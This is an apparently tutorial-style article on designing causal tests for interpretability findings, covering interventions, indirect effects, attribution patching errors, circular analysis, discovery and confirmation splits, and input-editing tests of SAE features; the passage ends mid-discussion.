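# Designing causal tests to validate correlational interpretability findings in neural networks

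## Why a correlation inside a network does not show a cause

In machine learning, interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. A network uses a long chain of arithmetic to turn an input, such as the beginning of a sentence, into an output, such as a score for each possible next word. Researchers split that arithmetic into components, which are parts of the network that they can read and change separately. A component can be a single neuron, the output of a whole layer, or an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another. The number or list of numbers that a component produces on a given input is its activation.

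Many interpretability findings start from a correlation between a component's activation and the network's behaviour. Someone runs a network on a few dozen sentences and notices a component that is strongly active whenever the network shows some behaviour and close to zero otherwise. This is a good reason to investigate the component further, but the component might still have no influence on the behaviour. To find out, the researcher has to set the activation to a different value, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. Researchers call this an intervention.

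### Observing an activation and setting it

Judea Pearl's standard notation distinguishes observing a component's value from setting it. For a component $a$ and an output $y$, $p(y \mid a=1)$ is the probability of $y$ among the runs in which $a$ happened to equal 1. The expression $p(y \mid do(a=1))$ is the probability of $y$ when an experimenter forces $a$ to equal 1, whatever value the input would have given it. These probabilities can differ because the inputs that make $a$ equal 1 are not a random selection, and they also fix the values of many other components.

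A unit can correlate perfectly with a network's output without affecting it. Suppose a made-up network chooses between "is" and "are" and has three nodes before its output. The first is the input, $x$, which is 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. The other two are units A and B, which both copy $x$. The output $m$ is the score for "are" minus the score for "is". The network computes it as $m = 4B - 2$, so A has no effect on it.

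| Run | A | B | m | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | 1 | 1 | +2 | are |
| Singular subject | 0 | 0 | −2 | is |
| Plural subject, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 | are |
| Plural subject, B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | is |

Unit A correlates perfectly with the behaviour but has no effect on it. Observation alone cannot reveal this, because A and B have the same value on every input, so every statistic is the same for both, however many sentences are observed. The property $x$ is a confounder, a common cause of A and of the output. In runs where A happens to be 0, the network never outputs "are", but when an experimenter forces A to 0, the network still outputs "are" whenever the subject is plural.

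Trained networks contain components that look much like unit A. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They fitted a linear probe, a simple statistical model that predicts a property from activations. On the harder versions of the task, its estimates of nesting depth correlated at about 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the depth information that the probe had found did not reduce the networks' accuracy on those versions. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link reduced it by about 1 point.

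The bracket networks are less clear-cut than the toy example, because further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the attention goes. It is safer to conclude that the networks can work without those directions than that they never use them.

Some larger models also show a gap between what can be read from their activations and what changes their output when edited. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether the broader category of a term is readable from activations, and whether editing the relevant directions changes the model's word predictions. Two Llama models scored fairly well on both tests, but Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on the readout and poorly on the edit. A readout can also be too imprecise to locate an effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through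 Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe along one vision-language direction in Chameleon-7B was informative throughout layers 0 to 15, while intervening along that direction had its largest single-layer effect at layer 5.

### Why reading the weights is not enough

Unlike a brain, a neural network is completely open to inspection. Researchers can read all its weights, the fixed numbers that determine how one component affects the next, and record every activation. In the toy network, this would be enough to show without an experiment that A does not cause $m$, since A does not appear in the formula for $m$.

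In 1986, David Rumelhart and colleagues checked their networks by inspecting each weight and activation, according to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of causal methods in interpretability. As networks grew, the rules that researchers extracted became too numerous for anyone to follow. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by present standards, has about 117 million parameters.

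A network's weights don't show in advance what effect changing an activation will have, and the network's size is only part of the reason. In a transformer, each attention head adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which every later layer reads. A head therefore influences the output both directly and through any later component that uses its contribution, and these effects may reinforce or cancel one another. The later steps are also nonlinear, so the effect of a change depends on what all the other components are doing on that particular input. Finding out what would have happened with a different activation requires an intervention, in which one substitutes the new value and redoes the later arithmetic. Access to the weights makes this experiment possible and easy to run.

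Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether a probe's weights can identify the features that affect a model's answers. The probe reads truth and falsehood from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Using a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few active "features"), they listed the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights. They also listed the features to which the model's own True/False score was most sensitive. The top 100 of each list had only 12 features in common. Removing features that were on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing features from the probe's list alone flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent.

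Some of that contrast is built in, because features counted as shared only if the output was sensitive to them. When the researchers chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, the gap shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent. The probe's weights clearly predicted what the model uses better than chance, but not well enough to replace the experiment.

### Total effect and indirect effect

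An intervention needs a value to set the component to, and a convenient source is a second input. Take a clean input, which brings out the behaviour, and a corrupted input, which matches it closely but does not. Let $m(x)$ be some numerical measure of the behaviour on input $x$. The total effect of the change in input is

$$TE = m(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

The indirect effect through a component $a$ is the part of that change which appears when only $a$ receives its corrupted value:

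$$IE(a) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{corrupted}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Here $a_{\text{corrupted}}$ is the component's activation when the network runs on the corrupted input. In the toy network, with a plural subject as the clean input, the total effect is −4. The indirect effect through B is also −4, and the indirect effect through A is 0.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) defines the indirect effect in this form. One of its examples pairs "The teacher" with "The teachers" and measures the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A neuron matters for the choice of verb on this pair if this difference changes a lot when the network processes "The teacher" with that neuron set to its value from "The teachers". Mueller and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so a large positive value in one paper can correspond to a large negative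 value in another. The indirect effect also depends on the pair. A component that signals that a verb is due could be indispensable and still have an indirect effect of zero, because its activation is the same on both inputs.

Causal mediation analysis came to language models from medicine through Pearl's work. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators, like the aspirin. In their example, the model follows "The nurse said that" with "he" at a probability of 3.1 per cent and "she" at 22.4 per cent, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1. They measured how much of such a shift passes through a given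 component (the indirect effect) and how much remains when the input changes but the component keeps its old value (the direct effect). The two effects added up to roughly the total in their experiments, which surprised them because this isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear system.

Vig and colleagues also point out that a researcher can run the same sentence through a network with and without the intervention, whereas a doctor cannot give the same patient drug A and drug B at the same moment and compare the outcomes. Because the network's scores are a fixed function of the input, the difference for one pair of inputs is exact, with no sampling error.

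Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about a kind of sentence rather than a single pair, so they need the average of $IE(a)$ over a whole population of inputs. They can't run every input, so they estimate this average from a sample. The more the effect varies from input to input, the more uncertain the estimate is. Measuring each effect exactly does not make up for a small or unrepresentative sample.

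### A running example: indirect object identification

The best-known example of causal testing in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, and the paper named the task indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also used IOI as a test bed, partly because the right answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), which makes success easy to score.

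Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the raw score (logit) for the correct name minus that for the other name. Over 100,000 examples it averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time. For a sentence with a difference of 3.56, the network gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

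The matching corrupted sentences used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no single right answer. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output by transplanting activations from these sentences, one head and one route at a time. They arrived at 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which they claim form a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that carries out the task.

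| Class of head | Number | Role in the published account |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the following position |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
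| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers stop working |

This account uses both correlational and causal evidence. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero) is one of the name movers. The more attention a name mover pays to a name, the more strongly its output points towards that name, with a correlation above 0.81. This is consistent with the head copying names, but it could still be another unit A. The head belongs in the explanation because replacing its activation with the one from a three-name sentence causes a large drop in the logit difference.

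### Four claims that need different evidence

Papers often move between claims about a component that sound alike but mean different things. The weaker claims are that the component contains certain information or that it responds to a property of the input. A stronger claim is that it affects the output, and the strongest is that it is the mechanism behind the behaviour. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that interpretability should adopt the standards of causal inference. They use Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual to set out which claims each kind of evidence supports.

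A probe is enough to show that information is present. If a probe predicts sentiment from layer 12 with 92 per cent accuracy on new text, Joshi and colleagues would allow the claim "sentiment is linearly decodable from layer 12", but not "layer 12 computes sentiment". Even the first claim needs some care, because sufficiently flexible probes can learn to predict random labels.

To show that a component responds to a property, the researcher has to change that property in the input, keep the rest of the text as constant as possible, and check that the activation changes too. A probe cannot show this when properties occur together in the data. If all the positive reviews in a dataset are about films, a component that appears to track sentiment may instead track whether the review is about a film. Editing the input is an intervention, but it only shows that the input influences the component,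 and unit A in the toy network would fully pass this test.

Showing that a component affects the output requires intervening on it. Joshi and colleagues use head 9.6 as an example. If replacing its activation with the one from another prompt changes the answer, this shows that intervening on the head changes indirect object identification (IOI) behaviour under the tested conditions, but not yet that it will do so for every sentence of this type.

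It would also be unjustified to call head 9.6 the IOI mechanism, because that would mean that the behaviour depends on the head and that no other part of the network could do the same work. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. Finding one set of components with an effect does not rule out others.

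Joshi and colleagues go further and place claims about mechanisms on the counterfactual rung, which they think ordinary activation transplants do not reach. They argue that a statement about what would have happened on one specific run requires a model of everything that stays fixed. This looks too strict for a statement purely about activations, because nothing is left unobserved once the weights and the input are given, which is Vig and colleagues' point about running the same sentence twice. The requirement matters much more for claims about concepts. One can compute whether the output would have been Rome with particular numbers at layer 5, but the claim that layer 5 holds the landmark's location needs a further argument about which part of the activation represents the location.

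Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, and found that 53.5 per cent could be read as making a stronger causal claim than the method supported. Typically, researchers had shown an effect by intervening and then wrote that a component "encodes" something, or that they had found "the" circuit. The figure is uncertain because a language model classified the claims and agreement among seven models was moderate. It also drops to 47 per cent if conventional phrases like these do not count. The survey measures only wording, so it does not estimate how many of the underlying findings are wrong.

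## Choosing candidate components from a small set of inputs

Exact interventions take a separate run of the network for each component on each input, so researchers can rarely test everything. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) counted about 2.7 billion neuron activations in *AtP* for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model from DeepMind. Researchers therefore score all the components with a method that takes little compute and intervene only on those with the highest scores. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) describe the same order of work in their survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, where researchers form hypotheses using methods that only observe activations and then test them with interventions.

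When researchers search thousands of components using only a handful of inputs, some components will match the behaviour by chance, and the scores of the top-ranked ones will usually overstate how well they match it.

### The usual screen

A screen starts with a contrast set, which is two groups of inputs that should differ only in the property under study. To study the choice between "is" and "are", a researcher could use ten sentence openings with a plural subject ("The teachers near the door") and the same ten with a singular subject. The researcher runs the network on all twenty and records every component's activation at a chosen position, often the last token, where the network predicts the verb. The researcher then scores each component by how well its activations separate the two groups and keeps the top few.

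The simplest score is the difference of means, $\bar a_+ - \bar a_-$, where $\bar a_+$ is the component's average activation on the plural sentences and $\bar a_-$ its average on the singular ones. This favours components whose activations are large in general. Cohen's d corrects for that by dividing by the typical spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_+ - \bar a_-}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+ - 1)s_+^2 + (n_- - 1)s_-^2}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}.$$

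Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of inputs in the groups, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations. A third common score, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random plural sentence gives a higher activation than a random singular one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

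These scores can rank the same components differently. Suppose neuron P averages 10 on plural sentences and 8 on singular ones, with a standard deviation of 4, while neuron Q averages 0.6 and 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. P has the larger difference of means (2, compared with 0.5 for Q), but Q has the larger d (5, compared with 0.5) and the larger AUC (almost 1, compared with about 0.64, if the activations are normally distributed).

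Researchers also rank components by the weights of a linear probe, which uses all the columns at once. For example, logistic regression estimates the probability that the subject is plural as $1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot a + b)})$, and researchers use the size of $w_i$ to score component $i$. This weight depends on which other components are in the probe. If two units carry the same signal, like A and B in the toy network, one fitting method will split the weight evenly between them and another may give it all to either one.

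Probe weights are especially unreliable when there are more components than inputs, because the probe can then fit any labels. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte et al., 2009) compares separating 100 points in a 100-dimensional space to separating two points on a plane with a line, which is always possible. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so a probe on it can perfectly separate 40 sentences even if they were labelled by coin toss.

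### Attribution patching

All of these scores measure how well an activation goes with a label. Attribution patching instead estimates the indirect effect of a component, without running the intervention. It takes the gradient of the measure $m$, which is the rate at which $m$ would change if the activation changed by a tiny amount, and multiplies it by the change that the intervention would make:

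$$\widehat{IE}(a) = (a_{\text{corrupted}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Two ordinary runs give the activations on the clean and corrupted inputs, and one backward pass, as in training, gives the gradients for all components. In the toy network the estimate is exact because $m = 4B - 2$ is linear in B. B has a gradient of 4 and changes by −1, so its estimate is −4. A has a gradient of 0, so its estimate is 0. Attribution patching can therefore tell A from B, which no score based only on activations and labels can do.

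In a real network the relation between an activation and the output is usually curved, so a straight-line estimate can be far off. For example, suppose an attention head divides its attention between two words, and its weight on one of them is $w = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ measures how strongly the head prefers that word. If $s$ is 6 on the clean input and −2 on the corrupted one, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at $s = 6$, with a gradient of about 0.0025, so the estimated change is −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02. This estimate is about 45 times too small, and the component would drop far down the list of candidates.

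Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of saturation causes many of the method's false negatives. Another cause is cancellation. A component might raise the score by 10 directly and lower it by 9 through later layers, for a net effect of 1. If the method overestimates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, at −9.9, it estimates a net effect of 0.1. Their improved version recomputes the attention weights exactly before applying the linear approximation, and averages several estimates, each computed with the gradient blocked through one layer.

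Measured errors in attribution patching's estimates vary a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components. The estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the exact effects and tended to be about twice as large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined the five components with the largest exact effects on each task. The average error on these components was 15 to 22 per cent of the range of exact effects for indirect object identification (IOI) in five models, but 42 to 69 per cent for recalling facts. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 ranked 7th on IOI by exact patching but 27th by the estimate, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads by the estimate would have missed it.

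Zhang and Wang reduce the error by adding the next term of the expansion. The corrected estimate is $\widehat{IE}(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, and it requires one more backward pass. The size of the added term relative to the original estimate also helps identify inaccurate estimates, and they recommend correcting an estimate once this ratio reaches 0.3. For head 4.11 the ratio was 1.32, and the correction moved the head up to 12th. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were off by that much.

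Given errors of this size, the top-ranked components need to be tested with exact interventions before anyone relies on them. Kramár and colleagues patch each component exactly, in order of estimated effect. Checking 50 heads takes only 50 runs per prompt, and it removes components whose effects were overestimated. It can't recover components that were ranked too low, so they also patch random groups from the rest of the list to put an upper limit on how much they have missed.

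In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measure a representative sample of components exactly, then shift the estimates for the rest by the sample's median error. They do this because many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17 to 26 per cent less error than using the same computing time to verify only the largest estimates.

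Exact patching removes the approximation error, but it measures a component's effect only on the prompts tested. If the researcher chose the component because it scored well on those prompts, its average effect on them will tend to overstate its effect on others.

### How many candidates luck produces

Suppose a screen covers 16,384 units, a common size for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and none of them is related to the property. Suppose also that their activations are independent and continuous, so there are no ties. With five plural and five singular sentences, there are 252 equally likely ways to choose which five get the highest activations, and only one of them puts the five plural sentences on top. Each unit therefore has a 1 in 252 chance of separating the groups perfectly in the predicted direction, and about 65 of the 16,384 units will do so.

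| Inputs per group | Chance that one unit without signal separates them perfectly | Expected number among 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 20 | 819 |
| 5 | 1 in 252 | 65 |
| 8 | 1 in 12,870 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.09 |

These numbers double if the researcher accepts separation in either direction. They also grow quickly if the researcher accepts imperfect separation. With five inputs per group, about 260 units without signal reach an AUC of 0.92 or more. In an SAE with about a million features, the same group sizes would produce more than 4,000 perfect separations by chance.

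Cohen's d behaves similarly. For a unit without signal and $n$ inputs per group, d varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2/n}$. The largest of 16,384 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 4 standard deviations above the mean. With 20 inputs per group, the largest d among units without signal is therefore about 1.3, and with 1,000 it is about 0.18. By Cohen's own convention 0.8 is a large effect, yet at 20 per group roughly 100 of these units would exceed it. (With only five per group the bell-curve approximation breaks down, and the largest d is typically above 4.)

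Real SAE features break both assumptions, since most of them are zero on most inputs and many are correlated. A feature that fires at random on one input in twenty will almost never fire on all five plural sentences and none of the singular ones, so perfect separations by luck are rare, but partial ones are very common. Such a feature has about a 16 per cent chance of firing on exactly one plural sentence and no singular ones, which gives it a d of 0.63. If all 16,384 features were like this, about 2,600 would get that score.

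Correlation among features doesn't change the expected number of false candidates, but it makes them occur in clusters. A screen might find no false candidates on one contrast set and several hundred on another, and a researcher could easily mistake a large group of similar features for strong evidence.

Shuffling the labels deals with both complications. The researcher reassigns "plural" and "singular" at random (within pairs, if the sentences are paired), repeats the whole screen, and counts how many features pass. Repeating this many times shows how many features to expect to pass by chance with this SAE. Running the screen on a network with random weights is another useful comparison.

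*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAE features, which often match recognisable concepts, help when training data is limited. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, they ranked the features by difference of means, trained a probe on the top 16 or 128, and compared it with ordinary methods that used the raw activations. For training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples, they simulated a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on validation data. Adding the SAE probes to the options brought no average improvement at any training size.

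One of their tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. An automatic labelling system described one of the eight features with the largest differences of means as mentions of living rooms, and another as objects and materials from scientific experiments. When the researchers changed the language of the sentences, a probe that used only the most relevant feature did slightly better than one that used all eight. Pruning features this way helped on two of the three tasks where they tried it.

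A more formal method limits the share of false candidates. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) took the 512 most active SAE features in one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M and tested how well each predicted whether 4,096 film reviews were labelled positive or negative, compared with a synthetic "knockoff". The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but no connection to the labels. A feature passes if it predicts the labels much better than its knockoff does. With a target of at most 10 per cent false discoveries, 129 of the 512 features passed.

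The guarantee depends on knowing how the activations are distributed, but Enkhbayar modelled them with a bell curve even though they are often exactly zero. The paper also goes too far in treating the other 75 per cent as noise, because a feature with a real but weak signal can fail the test. The labels describe the reviews rather than the network's output, so passing the test shows only a correlation.

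### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest scorers also exaggerates the scores of components that do carry signal. Suppose a feature's true d is 0.5, and a researcher with 20 inputs per group sets a threshold of 1.3 to exclude chance results. The feature has about a 1 in 175 chance of passing. When it does pass, its measured d averages about 1.4, nearly three times the true value. With 1,000 inputs per group, the threshold could be 0.18, and the same feature would almost always pass, with a measured d close to 0.5.

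Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse. It is worst in studies with low power, meaning a low chance of detecting a real effect. In simulated tests in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (2014), power was 0.78 with 16 observations per group, 0.46 with 8 and 0.22 with 4. In *Power failure* (2013), Button, Ioannidis and colleagues found that neuroscience studies had very low power on average, and warned that low power leads to overestimated effects and poor reproducibility. *Power-up* (2017), a later reanalysis, gives the median power they found as 21 per cent and says that the result provoked considerable debate.

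Detecting an effect in so few inputs does not show that the effect is strong. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* (2020) explains that when only large estimates can pass the threshold, noise will have inflated many of those that do.

### Circular analysis

The winner's curse becomes a serious mistake when a researcher uses a dataset to select components and then presents their scores on that dataset as evidence. Neuroscientists call this practice circular analysis or double dipping, and they publicly debated it in 2009.

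Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, noticed that brain-imaging papers often reported correlations above 0.8 between personality measures and activity in some part of the brain. They calculated that, because both measurements are noisy, even a perfect underlying relationship should produce a correlation of at most about 0.74. They asked researchers how the correlations in 55 papers had been computed, and got answers for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had searched thousands of voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) for those that correlated with the personality measure, then used the same data to report the correlation in just those voxels.

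Vul and colleagues showed that the same procedure gives very high correlations on pure noise in a simulation with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels. They also searched 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days and found some whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated, but attributed this mainly to small samples combined with strict thresholds. The example with a true d of 0.5 shows the same mechanism. The two explanations call for different fixes, because measuring the selected voxels again on new data corrects the inflated correlations, but only a larger sample will find the many real effects that the threshold excluded.

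Splitting the data into training and test sets also doesn't prevent circularity if the components were selected using all of the data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels this way before dividing the data in half. From these voxels, a classifier identified the kind of object a person was looking at and the task they were doing, each with over 90 per cent accuracy. Running the same analysis on random numbers gave equivalent results. When they selected voxels using only the training half, accuracy for the task fell to chance, while accuracy for the object category fell to about 75 per cent and remained significant. The task result was therefore an artefact, while the object result was real but exaggerated. Of 134 brain-imaging papers from 2008 that they examined, 42 per cent contained at least one circular analysis, although they did not think the main claims of all these papers were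 wrong.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. A researcher might choose the 16 best SAE features using all the available prompts and then report the cross-validated accuracy of a probe on those 16. A subtler version is to drop the prompts that did not activate the favoured feature, on the grounds that they are unclear examples. A network's activations have no measurement noise, so the luck comes entirely from which inputs the researcher used, and rerunning the network on those inputs will reproduce it exactly.

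### Separate discovery and confirmation sets

The remedy is to choose candidates on one set of inputs, the discovery set, and test them on another, the confirmation set. This works well even when both sets are small. If a screen of five inputs against five yields 65 false candidates, on average only about 0.26 of them will also separate a new five against five. For components that do carry signal, the confirmation set gives an effect estimate that selection has not inflated. For example, when Tiwari and colleagues split their data this way, they found a smaller advantage for the features they had chosen for their influence on the answer.

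Researchers have to split the inputs into discovery and confirmation sets before making any choice that depends on the results, including the layer, the token position, the threshold and the prompts to exclude. They can use a confirmation set only once, because if they adjust the threshold after a disappointing result, those inputs become part of the discovery set. The two sets should also contain different words. Marks and colleagues found their circuits on one set of sentence pairs and evaluated them on another set with different words. They left the first third of each circuit out of the evaluation because components in the early layers mostly respond to specific words, so those found on one set could not be expected to work on the other.

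*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment that also used separate data for the causal test. The researchers trained SAEs on two small Pythia models with 60 per cent of the data. On another 20 per cent, they labelled each feature with the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active. They took the 150 most strongly associated features from each of four layers and removed them one at a time on the remaining 20 per cent. A feature counted as supported if removing it hurt prediction of its labelled token significantly more than other predictions. Of the 405 features with a usable comparison, 45 per cent were supported, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features with similar activity.

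The association was a very good guide to where to look, but the causal test did not confirm it for more than half of these features. Some may have failed because the test was too weak to detect a small effect. The success rate varied between layers, from 24 to 58 per cent, so one layer's rate is a poor predictor of another's.

Testing a component on new inputs of the same kind will not reveal that it tracks the wrong property. If the plural sentences in both the original and new inputs are always longer than the singular ones, a component that detects length will appear to detect plurals in both sets. Researchers have found this problem in SAE features said to encode reasoning, and detecting it requires edited inputs.

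### What a small set is good for

A small contrast set can detect large effects. If a feature stays near 0 on ten singular sentences and near 5 on ten plural ones, with no overlap, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search through 16,384 features. But such a small set can't rank components with modest effects or measure how large those effects are.

Matched pairs make small sets more informative. If the two sentences in a pair differ in one word, they share much of what makes activations vary, such as topic and length, and its effect cancels in the difference. If a unit's activations on the two members of a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the estimated difference is a tenth of what it would be for unpaired sentences, so ten pairs are as informative as a hundred unpaired sentences in each group. However, selection has to use the size of the difference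 as well as its direction. A unit without signal has a 1 in 32 chance of being higher on the plural member of all five pairs, so about 512 of 16,384 such units would pass on direction alone. It would take 14 pairs to reduce the expected number to one.

Small sets are also a quick way to reject hypotheses. If someone proposes that a feature is active whenever the subject is plural, a few sentences with clearly plural subjects where the feature is inactive refute the claim without statistics. Discarding a component because its average difference looks small is riskier, since it is easy to miss a moderate effect with ten inputs. A component that behaves identically on both groups may still be essential to the behaviour, so some causal tests should include components that did not pass the screen.

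A small set of inputs is enough to produce a definite prediction, which the researcher should write down before running the intervention. "This feature is involved in verb agreement" is too vague, because almost any result could be made to fit it. A better prediction names the feature, the intervention, the measure, the expected direction and the smallest effect that would count as support: "On 200 new sentence pairs, replacing this feature's activation on the plural sentence with its value on the singular one will lower the logit difference between 'are' and 'is' by at least 0.5 on average." If the researcher tests several candidates, the standard of evidence must also account for the number of causal tests.

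## Testing what a component responds to by editing inputs

When the plural sentences in a contrast set are also longer, editing the text can show whether a component responds to plural subjects or to length. The researcher changes the subject from plural to singular while keeping the length fixed, then changes the length while keeping the subject the same, and checks which edit changes the activation.

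### Three kinds of edit

Suppose a feature is active at the end of "The teachers near the door", and the hypothesis is that it responds to plural subjects.

- **Insertion** puts a suspected trigger word into text that lacks the property. "The note from the teachers" contains the plural word but has a singular subject. If the feature is still active, the word is enough to activate it.
- **Paraphrase** keeps the property and changes the wording, as in "Both instructors by the entrance". If the activation disappears, it depended on the original words.
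- **Counterexamples** are inputs that the researcher writes to break a stated hypothesis. "The news" ends in "s" but takes a singular verb, while "The children" is plural without an "s". This pair separates a feature for plural subjects from one for a final "s".

Editing an input almost always changes more than one thing. Inserting a word makes the text longer and often ungrammatical, so the researcher also needs a control edit that inserts the same number of unrelated words.

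### So-called reasoning features

Several papers have identified SAE features as "reasoning features" because they are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. But step-by-step reasoning also contains many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "first, I need to". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the phrases.

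They ran each model on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary texts, all cut to 64 tokens, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d. They did this for 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. For each feature, they took a few of the tokens on which it was most active (typically three) and inserted them into ordinary texts. They tried eight insertion methods, compared 500 edited texts with 500 unedited ones, and classified the feature by the method with the largest effect. In the table, $p$ is the probability of a difference at least that large if insertion had no effect. The last column pools the 14 main configurations.

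| Class | Effect of insertion | Share of 1,400 features |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d ≥ 0.8 and p < 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 ≤ d < 0.8 and p < 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 ≤ d < 0.5 and p < 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d < 0.2 or p ≥ 0.05 | 26% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45 to 90 per cent of features responded at least weakly across the 14 main configurations, and 43 to 96 per cent across all 22. The strength of the response varied a lot between models. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8 per cent of features were fully token-driven.

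Luck explains very little of this, because with 500 texts per group, a feature that did not respond would have less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching d = 0.2 with any of the eight methods. The bigger problem is that the comparison texts had nothing inserted, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the text rather than from these particular words. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the methods, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70 per cent of features. Inserting three random words there would be an easy control.

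Insertion also did not fully reproduce the activations seen on reasoning texts. In the same configuration, it raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning texts, but raised the median only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts.

A feature that responds to "wait" might also respond to reasoning that doesn't contain the word, and inserting the word can't rule this out. Ma and colleagues tested for this with paraphrases and counterexamples, but only on the context-dependent features. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's strongest tokens and some of the reasoning that activated it, and had it propose what the feature detects. In each round, Gemini wrote five texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and five paraphrases of the reasoning that should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted as a false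 positive if it reached half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it stayed below 5 per cent of that highest activation. The search stopped after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the results.

They tested 248 features this way, up to 20 from each main configuration, and none passed. None of the 126 features they tested in the other eight configurations passed either. One feature was active on a text about dividing 17 sweets between two children. Gemini generated the hypothesis that the feature detects first-person planning phrases like "I need to". Instructions for assembling a bookshelf, written in that style, activated the feature strongly, while a paraphrase of the division without those phrases ("17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind")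 did not.

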